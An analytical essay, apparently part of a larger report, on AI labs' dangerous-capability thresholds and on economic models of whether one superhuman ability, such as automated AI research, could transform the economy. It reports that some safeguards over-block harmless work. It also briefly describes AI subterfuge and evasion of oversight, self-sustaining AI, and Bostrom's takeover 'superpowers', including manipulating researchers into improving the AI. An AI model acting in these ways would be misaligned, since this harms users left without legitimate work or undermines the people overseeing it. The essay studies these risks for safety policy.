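Google DeepMind similarly identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. A model that reaches none of the thresholds is acceptable without further safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is itself a small tree. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

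### Danger and generality are separate

Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that would matter strategically and that could arrive before or after AGI:

- **Pandemic AI** could create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** could run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Self-sustaining AI** could keep itself running indefinitely and acquire resources.
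- **Recursive AI** could carry out all of AI research without human input.
- **Superintelligence** would greatly exceed people in virtually every domain.
- **Replacement AI** could do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, which is a matter of economic impact more than of danger.

Superintelligence and replacement AI require great breadth, but pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI might not. A dangerous level of biological knowledge would barely raise the AGI score, because all of science counts for 2% of the total and biology is only one of the three sciences tested. A system could also score 100% without reaching any of the weapons thresholds, because the score measures what well-educated adults can commonly do, and very few of them could build such a weapon.

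A model may reach a safety threshold through a single specialised skill, so a developer who waited for a high AGI score before adding safeguards could act too late. For the same reason, reaching a safety threshold is not necessarily a step towards AGI.

### Combinations of moderate abilities

Thresholds in separate areas can miss a model that is moderately capable in all of them. Suppose each of the five routes starts at 2%, and an alarm goes off when any one exceeds 5%. A model that raises one route to 6% sets off the alarm with a total risk of 13.3%, but a model that raises all five to 4% doesn't, although its total risk is 18.5%.

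A single route to harm can also require more than one ability. If one step depends on persuasion and another on programming, a model that doubles the chance of success at each step makes the whole route four times as likely to succeed, perhaps without reaching the threshold in either area. OpenAI said in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact, and that it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency.

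Developers have since written some combinations of conditions into their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. None of these conditions would be alarming alone. Google DeepMind has an early threshold that combines the ability to understand the setting in which the model is running with the ability to get around basic oversight. Anthropic also publishes an assessment of overall risk every three to six months, which could cover interactions that the separate thresholds miss.

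These answers are good but partial, because a combined threshold only helps if somebody has thought of the combination beforehand. One possible remedy is a limit on the total, like the British driving test's limit on minor faults. A developer could require a full review if a model reached any one threshold or if its total score across all areas exceeded a limit.

When Google DeepMind updates a model, it looks at general benchmark results, among other things, to decide whether the new version needs another full assessment of its dangerous capabilities. It then uses separate thresholds to decide how to respond to the findings. Using a broad, compensatory measure to help with only the first decision seems sensible, since a high total shows that a model deserves attention but not which safeguard it needs.

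An "any" rule also depends heavily on which areas are on the list. Removing one area from an average of ten changes the result a little, but removing it from an "any" rule means that a dangerous ability in that area no longer triggers the rule. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, which the company now handles outside it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had downgraded or excluded key risks. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls this exploratory.

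### False alarms

As with any disjunctive rule, the more dangerous abilities a developer tests for, the more likely it is that at least one test gives a false positive. The safeguards added in response to a positive test can also block harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for people in one field, such as biologists.

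Besides blocking requests, safeguards can lower a model's performance on unrelated tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers reply that they can refine an alarm without removing it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Approved organisations can also apply for the version with fewer restrictions. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical ones, and a model that reaches one goes to a review first. If the reviewers find the risk acceptable and the model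 still far from the critical level, they may raise the alert threshold.

Some false alarms are worth accepting when a missed danger would be far worse. If precautions sacrifice 1 unit of value and would prevent a loss of 100, they are worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. So a company can reasonably act on a danger it merely can't rule out, as OpenAI did with Astra. The argument is weaker for precautions that sacrifice a lot and prevent little, so it supports a low threshold for review more strongly than a low threshold for blocking users.

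### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

People still have to judge each area under a disjunctive rule, even though the rule looks mechanical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks most of the decisions are good. He agreed that the November model hadn't reached the second biology threshold, but wanted Anthropic to state what result would count as reaching it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, similarly complains that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

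The sharpest disagreement was over whether the November model had reached the threshold for AI research. Anthropic decided it hadn't. Mowshowitz disputed this, citing METR's estimate that AI was making research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. The 1.9 figure is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although that doubling refers to the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

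A day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

The episode shows a limit of testing models one at a time, since the pace of research isn't a property of any single model. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had already suggested in October that policies on dangerous releases might need a companion policy on pace. On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic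 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

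## Is one superhuman ability enough for transformative impact?

Safety frameworks respond to a single dangerous ability because one can be enough to cause great harm. Some writers extend this reasoning to impact of every kind, arguing that AI that is superhuman at one important thing could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it is poor at much else. Many economists doubt this, because most production needs many steps and the weak ones limit the rest. The answer depends partly on how well strong inputs can substitute for weak ones, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. It also depends on whether AI can use its strong ability to build the abilities it lacks.

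### The argument that one is enough

Besides comparing transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Karnofsky gave a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, without their help, to develop a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, for about what human workers cost.
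- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, such as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

This is a disjunctive rule, but the first two descriptions are demanding. A system that can do everything a scientist does must be able to read papers, form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, so "science" is itself a conjunctive rule that requires all of these abilities. Karnofsky also notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, so a system could fit one of the descriptions and still not change the world that much.

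*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the older terms "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" both direct attention to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. "Transformative" requires neither quality but sets a very high bar for impact. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky worked, later published a note to stress that it meant an extreme change, since other people use the word for much smaller ones.

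Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists abilities that might be enough. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, these "superpowers" for an AI that wants to take control of the world include strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and the ability to amplify its own intelligence. An AI might start with only one of these and use it to get others. For example, strong AI research skills might let it build social skills, and the guide's discussion questions suggest that a very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it.

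Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson developed the argument about AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that handles the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the results. Each improvement would make the AI better at research, which would lead to further improvements. Eth and Davidson argue from past data that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites a critic, the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent a rapid takeoff.

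### Weak links

The opposing argument goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, which takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each quality qᵢ runs from 0 to 1. Ten tasks at 0.9 give about 35% of the possible output. Doing one of them perfectly raises this only to 39%. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Being superhuman at one task doesn't help much here, because quality stops at 1.

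Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the rest. Suppose a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks, and each hour adds 30 percentage points of quality. Every task then reaches 60%, and the product of the five qualities is about 7.8%. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, which raises them to 75%. The product then increases if the machine's quality is above about 25%, so a machine much worse than the worker can still be worth using.

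For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They conclude that indices which add up each task's exposure to AI will overstate job losses. Such an index is a weighted sum, which can't represent a job in which one unfinished task spoils the result.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to the whole economy. According to the summary of their work in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), bottlenecks may limit how much automation speeds up growth, but growth could explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

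### The elasticity of substitution

Both sides can use the same formula and put a different number into it. The standard production function with constant elasticity of substitution is a power mean, the kind of average that Fourati uses to score AI systems. Its exponent depends only on the elasticity:

p = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers switch between inputs. If σ is 2 and one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about 2% more of it relative to the other. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

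Suppose ten equally important inputs are all at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows output when AI makes some of them unlimited and the others stay at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Exponent p | One input unlimited | Five unlimited | Nine unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 1.37 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

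A project with ten sequential steps of a day each illustrates the second row. Making one step instant cuts the project from ten days to nine, so work goes 1.11 times as fast. Making five steps instant doubles the speed. Improving the instant steps further doesn't shorten the project.

The contrast holds even without the extreme assumption that one input is unlimited. If one input rises to 100 and the others stay at 1, output is still 1.11 with an elasticity of 0.5, but 3.6 with an elasticity of 2. If that input rises to 10,000, output with an elasticity of 2 is about 119. Even when inputs substitute well for each other, a single ability has to improve enormously to transform total output.

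The figures in the table also apply only if nobody changes jobs. The gains are larger if the inputs are tasks that people do and workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones. With an elasticity of 0.5, superhuman ability at one task still raises output only modestly, to 1.23, while superhuman ability at five tasks raises it to 4 and at nine to 100.

With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting one input from 1 to 0.01 reduces output by 91%, while making it unlimited raises output by only 11%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may therefore slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks. Someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system would need to break only one link that everything else depends on. The case that one ability is enough is therefore stronger for destructive change than for growth.

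### Estimates for the whole economy

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They use 0.3 in their main calculations.

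They also point to computers, whose share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

If AI makes the tasks behind a share s of current spending unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

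Jones and Tonetti apply this to software and to cognitive work. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. They roughly estimate cognitive work as half of all paid labour, which accounts for about a third of output.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These are one-off gains. A 50% gain would be very large by ordinary standards but small beside the industrial revolution, which kept raising incomes for generations. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out inventions that unlimited cognitive work might lead to, such as better robots for the physical tasks.

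Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI follows past patterns, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3, so their results differ because of how fast machines improve and take over new tasks.

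*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The expected timing of automation also matters. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13% by 2040 as the fastest scenario in the same research, apparently from a later version. The post predicts at least 30% because its author expects automation to come earlier.

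### Estimates for AI research

An elasticity for the whole economy may not apply to AI research, where the main inputs are researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 between scientists and computing power, and noted that the assumption was important. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how computing power per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

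The two models produced opposite results. In one, the elasticity was 2.58, so clever researchers could make up for scarce computing power by choosing better experiments. In the other, it was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

The models differ in what they count as an input. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper. The labs bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as happens when computing replaces labour. The second counts experiments close to the size of the lab's best AI models. As those models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still fell as a share of spending, so the labs weren't replacing expensive experiments with people. The right elasticity could be close to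 zero or well above 1, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in large AI models.

The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but nine to one is far from the assumed one to three. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot over the years, their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

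### Can one ability build the others?

The earlier table assumed the weak inputs stay weak. Suppose instead that one input is unlimited and AI uses it to improve the other nine. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling those nine raises output from 1.11 to 2.22, and doubling them again raises it to 4.44. Output grows as fast as the weak inputs do, even though the inputs are still complements. But if AI can improve only eight of the nine, output can never exceed 10.

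One superhuman ability can be enough for transformative impact, even in an economy full of weak links, if it can supply everything essential that is missing. Proving theorems doesn't obviously do that, but AI research might, because it produces AI with other abilities.

Historical evidence gives some support for the importance of automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure falls to 57%.

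Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies similar reasoning to AI research, assuming a fixed number of human researchers and chips. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Each chip must also do more and more research work, because otherwise automating further tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly.

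Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so the second condition barely holds. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the estimates. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

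The elasticity matters surprisingly little here. Knowing it exactly would remove about 2% of the uncertainty over whether progress keeps accelerating, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. The reason is visible in the formula for the first condition:

return = (rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

The central estimates give 3.45 with an elasticity of 0.61, and still give about 1.35 with an elasticity of zero. A low elasticity severely limits what AI can do with a fixed set of abilities, but it needn't stop AI that can do more and more of the tasks.

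This result depends on strong assumptions. Tadepalli measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. The human share then shrinks towards zero, with no permanent core of tasks that only people can do. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, a permanent core of 3% eventually brings growth back down to 0.5% a year. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right and the supply of chips is fixed, experiments remain a bottleneck however many research tasks AI takes over.

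In their summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding up the slow steps too. These efficiency gains help less if experiments have to grow along with the best models than if they can stay the same size.

### Narrow and broad abilities

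Even successful AI research might not produce every missing ability. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming, games and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, while AI improves slowly at work that is harder to judge.

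The same problem can occur within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the total falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts" that stall when the part AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

A narrow ability can still have effects outside its own area. Their example is a system that works to improve benchmark scores and discovers algorithms that learn from very little data and keep updating a model while people use it. Such a discovery could supply much of the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked and would be useful in almost every job.

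*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI research is well suited to this kind of feedback because AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world results. Chan and colleagues add that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Those delays would limit a fully general system as well as a narrow one, so they are a reason to doubt that transformation would be fast, but not to think it requires broad ability.

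### What has followed so far

By late 2026, AI was already superhuman at some tasks. It had solved famous open problems in mathematics, including those whose solutions OpenAI announced in August. If any single superhuman ability were enough for transformative impact, these results should already be transforming the economy.

There is little sign of transformative impact yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey came before the August proofs, and new technologies usually take years to show up in such figures, so it can't rule out a large effect later. But a proof does little for output until somebody finds a use for it and builds something.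 Jones makes a similar point about computers, which can invert a matrix very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the AI agent Co-Scientist how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not yet published the answer. Within two days the agent returned five possible explanations, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first.

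That would have saved years, but the agent only proposed the explanation, and the team's experiments confirmed it. Suppose a ten-year project spends four years finding the right hypothesis and six testing it. An instant hypothesis shortens the project to six years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from faster testing or from better hypotheses that need fewer tests.

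AI research is changing much faster. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The company sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. As Tadepalli notes, it publishes only overall shares, so outsiders can't tell which tasks remain to be automated.

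The task model gives a rough ceiling on research output. With an elasticity of 0.61, output could rise to at most 2.2 times its current level if AI had unlimited capacity for 26% of the work and people moved to the rest. The ceiling would be 5.9 times at 50% and about 370 times at 90%. These ceilings leave out the help AI gives with tasks people still lead. They also assume the remaining tasks are no harder for people than the ones AI has taken over, which may be optimistic. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

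Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that whole gain came from those 16 points, it would be only 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

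By this measure AI research had not reached the threshold, but 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point seems to be growing. Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% also suggests this, although it measures the share of work that AI leads, not the productivity AI adds.
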